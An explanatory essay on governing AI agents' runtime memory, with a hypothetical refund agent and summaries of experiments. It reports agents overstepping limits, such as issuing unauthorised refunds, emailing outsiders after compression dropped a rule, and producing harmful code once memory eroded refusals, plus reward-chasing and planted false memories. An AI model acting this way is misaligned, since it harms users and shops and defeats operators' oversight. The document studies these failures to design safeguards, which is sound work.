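# Keeping an AI agent's runtime memory separate from changes to its approved behaviour

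## What an agent carries from one task to the next

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions and tools, so it can take actions as well as answer. It might search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay out money. Many agents now also keep notes while they work, such as a customer's preference or a lesson from a failed attempt, and read them in later tasks. These notes are the agent's runtime memory. Writing them doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

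Memory of this kind is now an ordinary product feature. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that several AI labs carry information about a user into new sessions. *towards agents that learn*, by Letta, which makes similar software, counts memory management and skill learning among the central features of agent products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw.

A firm that deploys an agent can test one combination of model, instructions and tools before approving it, but it can't test the notes that the agent will later write and act on. One remedy is to keep the agent's memory separate from changes to its general behaviour. The memory serves a single running copy of the agent during its work, while changes to general behaviour go through a slower process of proposal, testing, approval and release.

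In a hypothetical case, a software firm supplies a customer-support agent to 200 online shops and runs a separate copy, or instance, for each shop. All the instances have the same model, instructions and tools, including one that pays refunds. The instructions allow refunds of up to $100 on orders less than 30 days old; other refund requests go to the shop's staff. Each instance has its own memory, which starts empty, and after a month all 200 memories are different.

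*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on how to judge deployed language models, places the decisive boundary in high-volume support between generating text and having authority to act. Its example is an assistant that may draft the explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. The invented agent is on the riskier side of that boundary because its refund tool gives it authority to act.

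### What determines the next action

At the moment of acting, a language model has only its weights and the text in its input, which engineers call the context. For an agent, that text includes the standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, any documents that the system has just retrieved, whatever part of the runtime memory the system has loaded, and the current task with the conversation so far. In one line:

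a ~ π( · | weights, instructions, tools, memory, task )

The agent draws its next action *a* from its policy π, a probability distribution over all possible actions that depends on everything to the right of the bar. Retrieved documents, such as a page of the shop's returns rules, count here as part of the task because the agent fetches them again each time.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the policy in much the same way and add a step that is easy to overlook. They separate the whole store, M, from the part of it, m, that the agent reads at a given moment:

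m = R( M, observation, task )

R is the retrieval step, which picks the entries that seem relevant. It may load only four entries from a store of thousands. AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, a practitioners' guide, explains that saving information does not make it visible to the model; the application has to fetch it and place it in the input.

Suppose that the instance for one shop has a long argument with a shopper and afterwards writes, "Refunding at once ends disputes faster than explaining the 30-day rule." The next day another shopper asks for a refund on an order that is 34 days old. The agent would have passed this request to the staff 95 times in 100 with an empty memory, but it does so only 60 times in 100 with the note in its input. (These numbers are invented too.) The weights, instructions, tools and task are identical in the two cases, so the difference in π comes from the memory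 term alone.

Writing a note to memory changes the agent's policy for every later task in which the agent retrieves it. The effect can be delayed. For example, a note about Christmas returns written in January may not reach the model's input until December, long after anyone would think to connect the agent's behaviour to the note.

### Kinds of runtime memory

People use the word "memory" for quite different things, some of which can change the policy more than others. The examples below come from the refund agent.

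| Kind | Example | How long it lasts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes within a task | "Photo received, waiting for the warehouse" | Until the task ends | The next steps of this task |
| Facts about one user | "The owner wants replies in French" | Until someone corrects or deletes it | Every later reply for that shop |
| Lessons from past tasks | "Refunding at once ends disputes faster" | The same | Choices in any task that resembles the old one |
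| Reusable skills | A saved script that looks up an order, checks the courier's record and fills in the refund form | The same | The ways of acting that the agent has at hand |
| Summaries made when the context fills up | "Lamp arrived broken, shopper is owed a refund" | The rest of the session, or longer if the agent saves it | Everything that depended on details the summary dropped |

Lessons deserve the most suspicion because they take the form of rules. Once a lesson is in the agent's input, it works as an instruction that nobody at the firm wrote, whereas a fact about one user mostly fills in a detail that the instructions left open.

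Summaries can introduce errors into an agent's memory. When a long session outgrows the context, agents commonly compress the older part into a few sentences, a method Letta, in another post, calls lossy and abrupt. AI Engineer's guide relays a case in which a memory system condensed a conversation about Thailand and Turkey as alternative holiday destinations into a profile that listed both as visited, although the user had been only to Thailand. In the refund agent, the same error would turn "the shopper may be owed a refund if the courier confirms the damage" into "the shopper is owed a refund".

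The kinds of memory also overlap. Hu and colleagues sort memory by function into working memory (the current task), factual memory and experiential memory (lessons and skills), but they point out that short-term and long-term memory need not be separate components. One store can play both roles, depending on when the system writes to it and reads from it. In *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a design for memory in organisations, the useful parts of a session's working memory move into the persistent store when the task ends. The design uses the word "promoted" for this, which is awkward because promotion in agent governance has the stricter meaning of a recorded decision to make a change part of the approved agent.

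### Why frozen weights do not settle the matter

The idea that an agent learns only through changes to its weights, while its memory just stores information, is appealing but may be too simple. It implies that an agent with frozen weights is still the agent that the firm approved, whatever its memory contains.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) draws the most careful distinction between storing notes and changing a model's weights. Its examples are three systems that later work on learning through text builds on. Reflexion stored written self-criticism after failed attempts, Voyager stored working code as skills, and MemGPT moved text in and out of the context much as an operating system pages memory. In all three, the weights stay the same from session to session, so an agent loses the competence it acquired if its notes are removed. The notes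 also help only when the agent reads them.

They add a theorem about cost. Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts and every task combines two of them. If the frozen model, even with good examples in its input, gets at most a fraction ᾱ of unseen combinations right, then reaching a target accuracy 1 − δ by storing examples takes at least

(1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ) × k(k − 1)/2

of them. For 50 concepts, a target of 90% and ᾱ of 60%, that is 919 of the 1,225 possible pairs. A suitable learner that updates its weights can need far fewer, because it can pick up the rule of combination itself. The result lapses wherever the model already reaches the target from its context, and Xu and colleagues say plainly that they have no experiment with matched computing budgets on a frontier model.

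Someone approving an agent has to judge the model together with its notes, because that is what the 200 shops use. Xu and colleagues ask a different question, what the model can do without notes, and their answer may be right. But they also grant that the combined system may improve substantially, and they think storing experience outside the weights was the right choice to ship. A system that can improve this way can also get worse, or just become different. Abbas and colleagues argue more generally that evaluation should cover the whole deployed system, including its retrieval, memory and escalation rules, rather than the model alone.

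There is evidence that stored text can improve an agent in ways usually left to training its weights. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) studied an embodied agent, one that acts in physical or simulated surroundings, and compared keeping its experience in retrieved memory with training it into the weights. In an exploratory comparison, adding retrieved memory to a model with fixed weights raised its success rate by 34 percentage points, nearly tripling it. In the preregistered comparison, the agent with retrieved memory beat an agent with the experience trained into its weights by 23 points, though the two also differed in their underlying weights. The study covers one kind of agent in one setting, and Xu and colleagues cite work on stored reflections that found the opposite. *MemRL* (2026) goes further by keeping the weights fixed and applying reinforcement learning, normally a way of training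 weights, entirely to the memory store. Each remembered experience has a score, and the reward from each new attempt raises or lowers the scores of the entries that the agent used.

The mathematics of the model blurs the line as well. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked at one block of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A block has an attention layer, which mixes in information from the context, followed by a small network whose first weight matrix is W. Let *v* be the attention layer's output for the current word without the note in the context, and *v′* its output with the note. Then define

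ΔW = W(v′ − v)vᵀ / ‖v‖²

Since vᵀv = ‖v‖², multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)v = Wv′. The block's output with the note is therefore exactly what it would be without the note but with slightly different weights. Dherin and colleagues point out that the hardware never computes this update, which is different for every word and vanishes when the note leaves the context. The algebra is also fairly simple and doesn't by itself show that a note teaches the model anything. But it does rule out the idea that text in the context is a weaker *kind* of influence than a change in the weights.

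*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines memory the same way for training and use, as any persistent state that a system writes and can find again later, and that then reliably affects the output.

### The online loop and the offline loop

A better line runs between two routes by which a change can reach the agent.

In the online loop, an instance works, writes to its memory and reads from it in later work. This can happen hundreds of times a day, and normally nobody reviews what the instance writes or reads. In the offline loop, records of past work become a proposed change to the agent in general, called a candidate. The candidate must pass a gate of tests and approval before it is promoted into the next release. A release is a numbered, fixed set of model, instructions, tools, skills and memory rules that the firm has approved for use.

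Text and weights can each change either at runtime or in the offline loop. Rewriting the refund instructions changes text, but it belongs in the offline loop. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that turns its notes into small weight updates while it is still working, and Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, list several other designs that change parameters during deployment. An operator who watched only the weights or only the text files would therefore miss changes to the other.

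Safety testing has so far relied on systems changing only through the offline loop. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how testers examine a fixed object and get a result that stays valid until the next discrete update, when they test again. This still mostly holds for the model, but each write to memory is a small update to the agent between tests.

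Neuroscience has a similar theory, called complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus quickly stores single episodes and the neocortex slowly learns general patterns from them. Abbas and colleagues conclude from it that a fast local change need not immediately become a global one. This is only an analogy, and findings about the brain don't show that a software gate will work.

*MOIRA* (2026), an agent for pair trading (betting on the price gap between two related assets), has two memories that change at different speeds. Its designers settle a global policy memory by replaying training data, then freeze it during testing. A daily memory holds the three most recent trading records and keeps updating during testing. Both memories are stored as text, and the model's weights never change. The global memory has to meet a low bar for an approval process, since the replay measures only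 cumulative return. The daily memory also feeds into every trade, so the agent's behaviour can still change while the global memory is frozen.

### What separation can and cannot mean

Useful memory changes how the instance that reads it acts. If an agent acted identically with and without its memory on every task, the firm could delete the memory and lose nothing. An operator can therefore keep a promise that "memory doesn't affect approved behaviour" only if the memory store is empty.

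The attainable aim is change that stays limited in scope, leaves a record and can't spread without approval.

Scope covers both who reads a note and what it can affect. The note about replies in French should reach one shop's instance and change the language of its replies, but it should not affect refunds. A note that the owner approved a $300 refund in March records a past approval, and AI Engineer's guide states that remembered permission does not count as current authority. The firm has to decide before deployment what memory may affect at all.

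After an odd refund, someone must be able to tell from the record which memory entries were in the agent's input, and which session, source, writer and release each entry came from. Without that, nobody can tell whether the refund was caused by a bad note or by the model.

If one of the 200 instances writes the lesson about quick refunds into its own memory, the problem stays in one shop. If it writes the lesson into memory that all the instances share, the lesson can become the working policy of 200 shops overnight, without a release or a decision. *Agent Zero Memory* presents this kind of sharing as a benefit because a lesson that one agent learns becomes available to every agent in an organisation, and it is a benefit when the lesson is right. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* names shared memory banks as one path along which goals and values, as well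 as tips, might pass between instances. In a separated design, the lesson can still reach all 200 shops, but it must first pass through the gate as a candidate.

Even if no notes could pass between the 200 instances, many of them could still learn the same bad lesson independently, because they share a model and instructions and meet the same kind of impatient shopper. So the firm would still have to watch what the instances do.

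## How memory changes behaviour when nobody has released a change

An agent's behaviour can change a great deal without a new release. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. They let it work on ordinary software-repair problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its own attempts. With those strategies in its input, the agent refused only 54.4%.

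The agent ran on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights never changed. Given harmful requests from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, it produced harmful code 0.6% of the time before the repair work and 20.6% afterwards, by the benchmark's own measure. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent no longer refused but didn't produce harmful code either. The experiment compares an agent that has the strategies with one that has no memory, so it doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' advice from the effect of simply having more text about finishing coding tasks. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

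Other, more detailed experiments point to six mechanisms by which memory changes an agent. None of them needs an attacker, and several can act on one agent at the same time.

| Mechanism | What it could look like in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Copying past outputs | The agent once refunded a late order by mistake, and it refunds the next one like it |
| Shortcuts learned from feedback | Refunds earn high ratings, so the agent starts to offer them unasked |
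| Preferences stored without their context | The owner hates queueing at the supermarket, and the agent skips the courier check |
| Constraints lost in summaries | "Ask me before refunding gift cards" disappears when the system compresses a long session |
| Stale facts | The agent sends a parcel to last year's returns address |
| Lessons damaged by rewriting | "Skip the photo if the courier confirms the damage" becomes "skip the photo" |

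### Copying past outputs

When a new task closely resembles one in memory, an agent's output tends to resemble the output stored with that task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this "experience following" in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They studied three agents: one that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one that plans a path for a self-driving car, and one that identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent retrieves one to four past cases to use as worked examples. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well behind the most capable ones.

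Every version of an agent began with the same starting memory. The researchers then varied what it could add.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

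For the health and driving agents, storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, but for the network agent it made almost no difference. The strict check in the last row stands in for a careful human reviewer, but it could see the right answers, which an operator rarely can.

Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so similar outputs don't by themselves prove that an agent is copying. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested the driving agent more directly, repeating each run with the same retrieved cases but replacing the agent's own stored paths with correct ones. The version with correct paths performed better from the start, and the gap widened during the run when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model to choose what to store. Only the stored outputs differed between the two versions, so errors in the agent's own paths must have caused the gap.

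The gap widens because the agent stores its mistakes, repeats them in similar tasks and stores the repeats too. If the refund agent wrongly refunds one late order in March, its memory holds one bad precedent, and by April it may hold five.

Deleting old records can help or hurt accuracy, depending on how the system selects them. When the system used a language model to judge which records had been useful and deleted the others, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. When it used the strict check for both adding and deleting records, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%.

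### Shortcuts learned from feedback

Many agents store both their actions and the ratings those actions received. This gives them a second way to go wrong, because the highest-rated action may not be the one the user or the firm needs.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a short history of past actions with the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, where calm reassurance had received good feedback before, the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the rewarded pattern against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without memory, none of the seven models tested did so in any of the cases.

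The researchers wrote these histories by hand and included the misleading pattern, so the 60% measures how readily a model follows a bad record. It doesn't estimate how often such records form in ordinary work.

Their 100-round simulation comes closer to answering that question. A service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers and built up its own memory, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its unsafe rate was stable until it jumped at round 60. The logs recorded that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

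This was one run with ten queries per check, so a single changed answer moves the rate by ten percentage points. The run shows that a sudden failure can follow a single event, and that five steady checks in a row gave no warning of it, but it can't show how common such failures are.

Shao and colleagues also tried telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. On average, this cut the unsafe rate in the feedback cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. It raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

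Outsiders can also plant false memories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is a benchmark that covers this, along with noisy tool results and biased feedback. It reports a substantial loss of safety that static warnings in the prompt didn't prevent.

### Preferences stored without their context

In the newspaper column *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate*, Pai imagines an agent that defaults to the cheapest vendor because somebody once mentioned a budget. The column offers no evidence that this happens, but a controlled experiment has produced very similar behaviour.

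In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 scenarios in which an agent has to use a tool for a professional task. The agent's memory contains five or six episodes from the user's private life that all show the same trait, such as impatience or thrift. The scenarios cover five traits and seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The scenario tests whether the agent sets the tool to check the data quickly when it should choose a comprehensive check.

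Each scenario has a set P\* of tool settings that matter for safety or quality. Let D be the settings in P\* that change from the value the agent chose without memory to a worse one. The degradation rate is then

r = |D| / |P\*|

If four settings matter and two of them get worse, r is 0.5. The researchers calculated r once with the biased memories and once with neutral memories of the same length and format. The difference between the two,

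Δ = r(biased) − r(neutral)

is what they call tool drift. Subtracting the neutral rate removes whatever effect comes from simply having memories in the input.

All eight models drifted. Their degradation rates were 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The scoring used fixed rules, so these figures don't depend on a language model's judgement.

The researchers deliberately selected worst-case scenarios. A language model wrote each scenario, a second model attempted it, and the first revised it over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. The researchers kept the highest-scoring version if it passed a human check. The results show how far private preferences can push an agent. Dabas and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens in real use, and worst cases can't show it.

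The model that wrote the memories was told which tool the agent would use, so it could have included words, such as "quick", that also appeared among the tool's settings. To test for this, the researchers gave each scenario memories written for a different scenario with the same trait and no shared wording. Drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. Shared words explain more than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 but only a small part of it in Gemini.

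In the main experiment, the agent saw every memory in full, including the private setting it came from. Real products usually pass memories through software that decides what to store and fetch. The researchers repeated the test with three such frameworks, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem, and drift persisted in all three. The frameworks often dropped the private setting and kept the preference as a general instruction. For example, a memory might say "the user prefers speed" without mentioning that the remark was about novels.

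Real tools have the kind of settings that make this possible. Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan 6,062 tools from a public registry, and it flagged 608 of them, or 10%, as open to drift. They then took 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools and tried to induce drift in each with the same worst-case method. It worked on 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case the agent created a software project containing code subject to health-privacy law and set it to public instead of private. (The researchers ran copies of the tools in isolation, so nothing was exposed.)

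The researchers also examined the internal activity of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Biased memories shifted that activity in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or cheap. When the researchers pushed the activity in the opposite direction, the model returned to the right setting in 49 of the 66 calls that had drifted. So in this model, at least, an anecdote about the user works partly as an instruction.

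Neither of the two defences tested was enough. A system prompt with instructions to judge the relevance of each memory and ignore the irrelevant ones lowered GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, but the rate with neutral memories was 0.07. A separate filter, run by a small model, removed every biased memory from the 105 scenarios, but private life and work are cleanly separate in those scenarios. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. For example, a memory that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer is relevant to planning meals because it suggests that the user is vegetarian.

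Memory systems also lose other context, such as whether the user agreed to a proposal and what limits it had. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audits what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored after a series of conversations. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed in 86% to 100% of cases. OpenJarvis kept the limits on a proposal, such as which task it applied to, in only 4% to 11% of cases. The refund agent could easily store "perhaps we could refund up to $150 during the sale" as "refunds up to $150".

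Even a change of tense in a stored note can change what an agent does. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) compared the notes that models wrote from pairs of statements like "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the models changed the first form, which hints that the job may be temporary, to "works" and left the second as it was. They never did the reverse. One model that later read such notes, GLM-5.2, acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. All 11 models tested as writers dropped the tense distinction, but the effect on readers was much less consistent. Another reader showed a smaller gap, one showed the opposite and others showed none.

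### Constraints lost in summaries

A firm may tell its agent never to email anyone outside the company. A user asks the agent to email a contract to an outside lawyer, and it refuses. Later the system compresses the session into a summary that records the state of the work but leaves out the rule. When the user asks again, the agent sends the contract.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment with nine similar tasks. Chen ran each task three times on each of seven models from different families, under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. A violation counted only when the agent's tool call carried out the forbidden action.

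No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one round of compression, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For comparison, models that were never given the rule did what it prohibits 47% of the time.

Long inputs can degrade a model's performance for other reasons, so Chen checked that the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long session without compression. It broke it 60% of the time when he gave it a summary without the rule, and never when he put the rule back into the summary.

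Which model wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than which model acted on it. In a smaller test on five tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. A firm that switches to a cheaper model for summaries may therefore change how its agent behaves, even if the agent's main model stays the same.

Compression raised violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a rule to write only in English, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points, because models' training alone tends to make them refuse requests that break those norms. A safety test that covers only the general norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

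The rule's location also matters. Rules in the system message, which many frameworks leave untouched when they compress, survived intact. When the same rules came from the user in conversation, violations rose by 50 points after compression, and when they came from a memory entry, violations rose by 45 points. In the refund agent, the $100 limit is probably safe because it belongs to the standing instructions, but the shop owner's request to be asked about gift cards is at risk because the owner typed it into a chat.

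Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. When he varied their length in a separate test, the violation rate was 7% with 300 words and 28% with 15, so an operator who uses longer summaries should expect fewer violations than the headline figure. But long-running agents compress more than once, and after four rounds of compression the violation rate reached 78%. Chen also ran each model on each task only three times per condition, so the figures for individual models are rough.

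*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment on five models. The agents never overstepped their constraints when they had the full session or a summary that kept the constraints, but they overstepped them 87% of the time when the summary left them out. The experiment used four areas of work where such failures were already frequent, so 87% is not a typical rate. The result for summaries that kept the constraints is more useful, because it means that shortening a session does not cause these failures if the constraints are preserved.

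### Stale facts and rewritten lessons

A note can be accurate when the agent writes it and become wrong later without anyone editing it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a memory as stale when the current record on a question no longer supports what the memory states. The note's provenance, the record of where it came from, stays correct. For example, the refund agent might note in March that the returns page gives a 30-day limit, and the shop might change the limit to 14 days in June. The note still points to a real page that did give 30 days in March, so checking only its provenance won't reveal that the limit has changed.

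Acting on stale notes can be worse than having no notes. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents navigating a simulated space with deadly squares, using a stored map that no longer matched the space. GPT-4o succeeded in 14.4% of runs when it relied on the old map and in 28.8% when it had no map. It died in 74.4% of runs with the map and 28.0% without. On Claude and Qwen models, having no memory was also competitive or safer. Checking each entry before use made memory safer on all four models tested. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stale note does more harm where one wrong step is fatal than it would in most office work.

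Better retrieval only partly solves the problem. Many systems fetch the notes whose wording is most similar to the current question, and an old returns address matches a question about returns as well as the new one does. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes one memory design that never deletes anything and ignores time when it searches. The audit of personal agents found that after the user revised a value, Hermes still held the old one in 27% to 47% of cases.

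An agent may also be given the right value and fail to use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 episodes in which the system had retrieved the latest value and placed it in the agent's input. The agent acted on it in only 30. This is the opposite of drift, since the agent behaves as if its memory were missing, but an operator who sees the wrong action can't easily tell the two apart.

Systems that tidy up their memories avoid some of these errors but introduce new ones. In *StaleBench* (2026), one method takes each new fact, finds the five most similar stored facts, and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each. The model sometimes deleted unrelated facts about other people, and for 13% of facts no version could then be found. A model reading from that memory still answered 87% of questions correctly, so the method worked fairly well on average, but its failures would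 be hard to spot because a deleted fact leaves nothing to inspect.

Tidying can also degrade an agent's lessons. Agents often merge new experience into an existing set of lessons, and because each version builds on the last, small errors add up. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that memory updated this way can become less useful as experience accumulates. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems its lessons came from.

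The experiment also varied how the model wrote the lessons. Letting it add lessons but not rewrite old ones raised the score from about 43 to 50, and hiding the old lessons while it wrote new ones raised it to 70. Both did worse than keeping the raw records of past attempts. This fits the results on summaries and preferences, where the trouble also began when a model condensed information.

### What an unversioned write costs the operator

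All these changes reach the agent through memory writes, which usually have no version number. The store keeps only the current text. The lack of earlier versions causes the operator the most trouble when something goes wrong.

Suppose that on 14 March the refund agent pays out on an order that is 34 days old, and the shop complains a week later. An engineer runs the same release on the same request. With an empty memory, the agent correctly passes the request to the shop's staff. It does the same with the shop's current memory, because the system has rewritten the note about quick refunds since 14 March. The engineer can't reproduce the failure and may put it down to chance.

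A snapshot, a frozen copy of memory at one moment, would change that. In the invented figures used earlier, the agent passed such a request to the staff 95 times in 100 without the note and 60 times in 100 with it. If every other request ends in a refund, 20 reruns without the note should produce about one wrong refund, and 20 with it about eight. That difference would be enough to suspect the note as the most likely cause. A single rerun would not be enough, because the agent acts correctly more often than not even with the note in its input.

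Finding the cause can be difficult even with good records. A stale note has a correct source, and a preference without its context looks like something the user could sensibly have said. When a summary has dropped a rule, a log of what the agent read will show nothing unusual unless it also covers what the agent read before the summary was made. Several instances may fail in the same week for different reasons. Without a way to tell these causes apart, the firm is likely to blame the model or the latest release, and going back to the previous release may not help because the notes stay in the store.

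Test results also stop being a reliable guide to how the agent will behave. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that the usual argument for an agent's safety covers one task at a time: if the prompt is clean and the agent has permission for its tool calls, it will behave well. That argument fails once the agent also acts on stored text.

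The experiments show that testing a fresh agent can be misleading. Every model had a perfect record in the 40 feedback cases without memory and in Chen's tasks before compression. A firm that used either set as its approval test would have passed all the models, including those that later failed more than half the time.

Testing with a full memory is better, but the firm then has to choose which of the 200 shops' memories to use, and they all keep changing. If each instance writes ten notes a day, the firm has 2,000 untested changes by the first evening, and its test report describes the agents only as they were that morning.

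## Deciding what may change at runtime and what needs a release

A firm whose agents write 2,000 notes a day can't test each one, so it has to decide in advance which kinds of change may happen without a test. To decide this, it needs a complete list of what can influence the agent. Such lists are often incomplete because much of what influences an agent isn't called "memory".

### Listing everything that can influence the agent

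One way to build the list is to trace a single action backwards. Suppose the refund agent has just paid a shopper $60. An engineer prints the full input the model received before the payment and asks, for each piece of text, where it was stored, what wrote it and what selected it for this task. The engineer then asks what gave the agent access to the payment system and what started it working on the case.

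Those last questions cover state that may never appear in the model's input. Ding and colleagues count an agent's permissions, login credentials, lists of open tasks and the triggers that start it working as persistent state, alongside its memories. They also include commitments in the outside world, such as a half-completed purchase, because someone must be able to trace each one to the stored record that authorised it. A saved credential can still give access long after the user meant it to lapse.

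The retrieval index is easy to miss. Many systems convert each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the current question. If the firm switches to a different embedding model, or loads eight notes instead of four, the agent reads different notes and may act differently, even though nobody has edited the notes.

Context summaries need two entries on the list, one for the text and one for the model and prompt that produce it. In Chen's experiment, the choice of summarising model affected rule-breaking more than the choice of acting model did.

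The agent runs skills, even though they can look like harmless files in a folder. A script saved after one successful refund may skip a check that didn't matter for that refund, and the agent can then reuse the script on orders where the check does matter.

The rules for what gets remembered are probably the easiest item to overlook. They include the prompt for extracting facts from a conversation, the limit on how many facts the model may keep, and how quickly old notes lose weight in a search. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a technical report by the Darwin Agent Team on memory for personal assistants, describes an internal review of 13 memory systems. These systems typically combined extraction, retrieval, pruning and presentation in 200 to 500 lines of tightly connected code, so changing one rule often meant rewriting the whole component. A team could easily log such a rewrite as routine maintenance,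 although it affects every note the agent writes from then on.

### Sorting the list

Five properties help to decide how each item may change:

- **Reach:** how many instances read it.
- **Lifetime:** how long it lasts.
- **Authority:** whether it gives the agent a fact or tells it what to do.
- **Reversibility:** whether the firm can restore the earlier state.
- **Visibility:** whether a person can see a change and judge its effect.

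Ding and colleagues use a similar set of six properties: authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. Actionability means whether an item serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment. Mutability means whether anyone may revise an item, which is what the sorting here has to determine.

The table applies the five properties to the refund agent. Its last column shows a cautious starting point, which a firm could relax.

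| State | Reach | Lifetime | Authority | Reversibility | Visibility | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch notes | One shop | One task | Mostly fact | Easy | High | At runtime |
| Context summaries | One shop | A session or longer | Both | Only if the firm keeps the original session | Low, because omissions don't show | Text at runtime; summarising model and prompt by release |
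| Facts about a shop | One shop | Until someone corrects them | Fact | Easy | High | At runtime |
| Open tasks and triggers | One shop | Until the task is done | Instruction | Easy until the agent acts | Medium | At runtime, within approved types |
| Lessons | One shop, or 200 if shared | Until someone deletes them | Instruction | Easy for the text, harder for later notes based on it | Medium | By release |
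| Skills | One shop, or 200 if shared | Until someone replaces them | Instruction | Easy for the code, not for payments made with it | Medium | By release |
| Retrieval index | Entries: one shop; settings: 200 | Until the next change | Selects facts and instructions | Easy if the firm keeps the old index | Low | Entries at runtime; embedding model and settings by release |
| Rules for what gets remembered | 200 shops | Until the next change | Instruction to the memory system | Hard, because old rules can't recover notes never written | Low | By release |
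| Permissions and credentials | One shop or 200 | Until someone revokes them | Power to act | Easy for access, not for payments made | High if the firm lists them | By release; the firm can revoke them at once |
| Standing instructions and tools | 200 shops | One release | Instruction | Easy | High | By release |
| Weights | 200 shops | One release | Both | Easy while the old model is available | Very low | By release |

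An item can change at runtime if it reaches only one shop and supplies a fact, but it needs a release if it reaches many shops or tells the agent how to act. Several rows are split in two because their contents and their rules need to be handled differently. For example, the agent can add a note to the index during a conversation, but it can't change how the index ranks notes.

The authority column records what the firm intends, but the model may not follow it. The experiment by Dabas and colleagues showed that a stored fact about the user can work partly as an instruction. Sorting therefore reduces the number of untested instructions but does not eliminate all of them.

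### A score for comparing kinds of state

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, offers a way to compare how hard different kinds of state are to govern. The framework divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, later training for alignment, self-description, memory, and weight changes during use. The self-description is a file that tells the agent what character and working style to adopt, and some agents can edit it themselves. Each layer gets a governance-load score:

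g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set at 0.05, stops the score from becoming infinite when a layer is almost invisible.

For memory, Tallam sets μ = 0.7, c = 0.8, r = 0.35 and o = 0.55:

g = 0.7 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61

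The self-description changes more often, with μ = 1, but it is a short text that anyone can read, compare with the last version and restore:

g = 1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.05) = 0.025 / 1.05 ≈ 0.02

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
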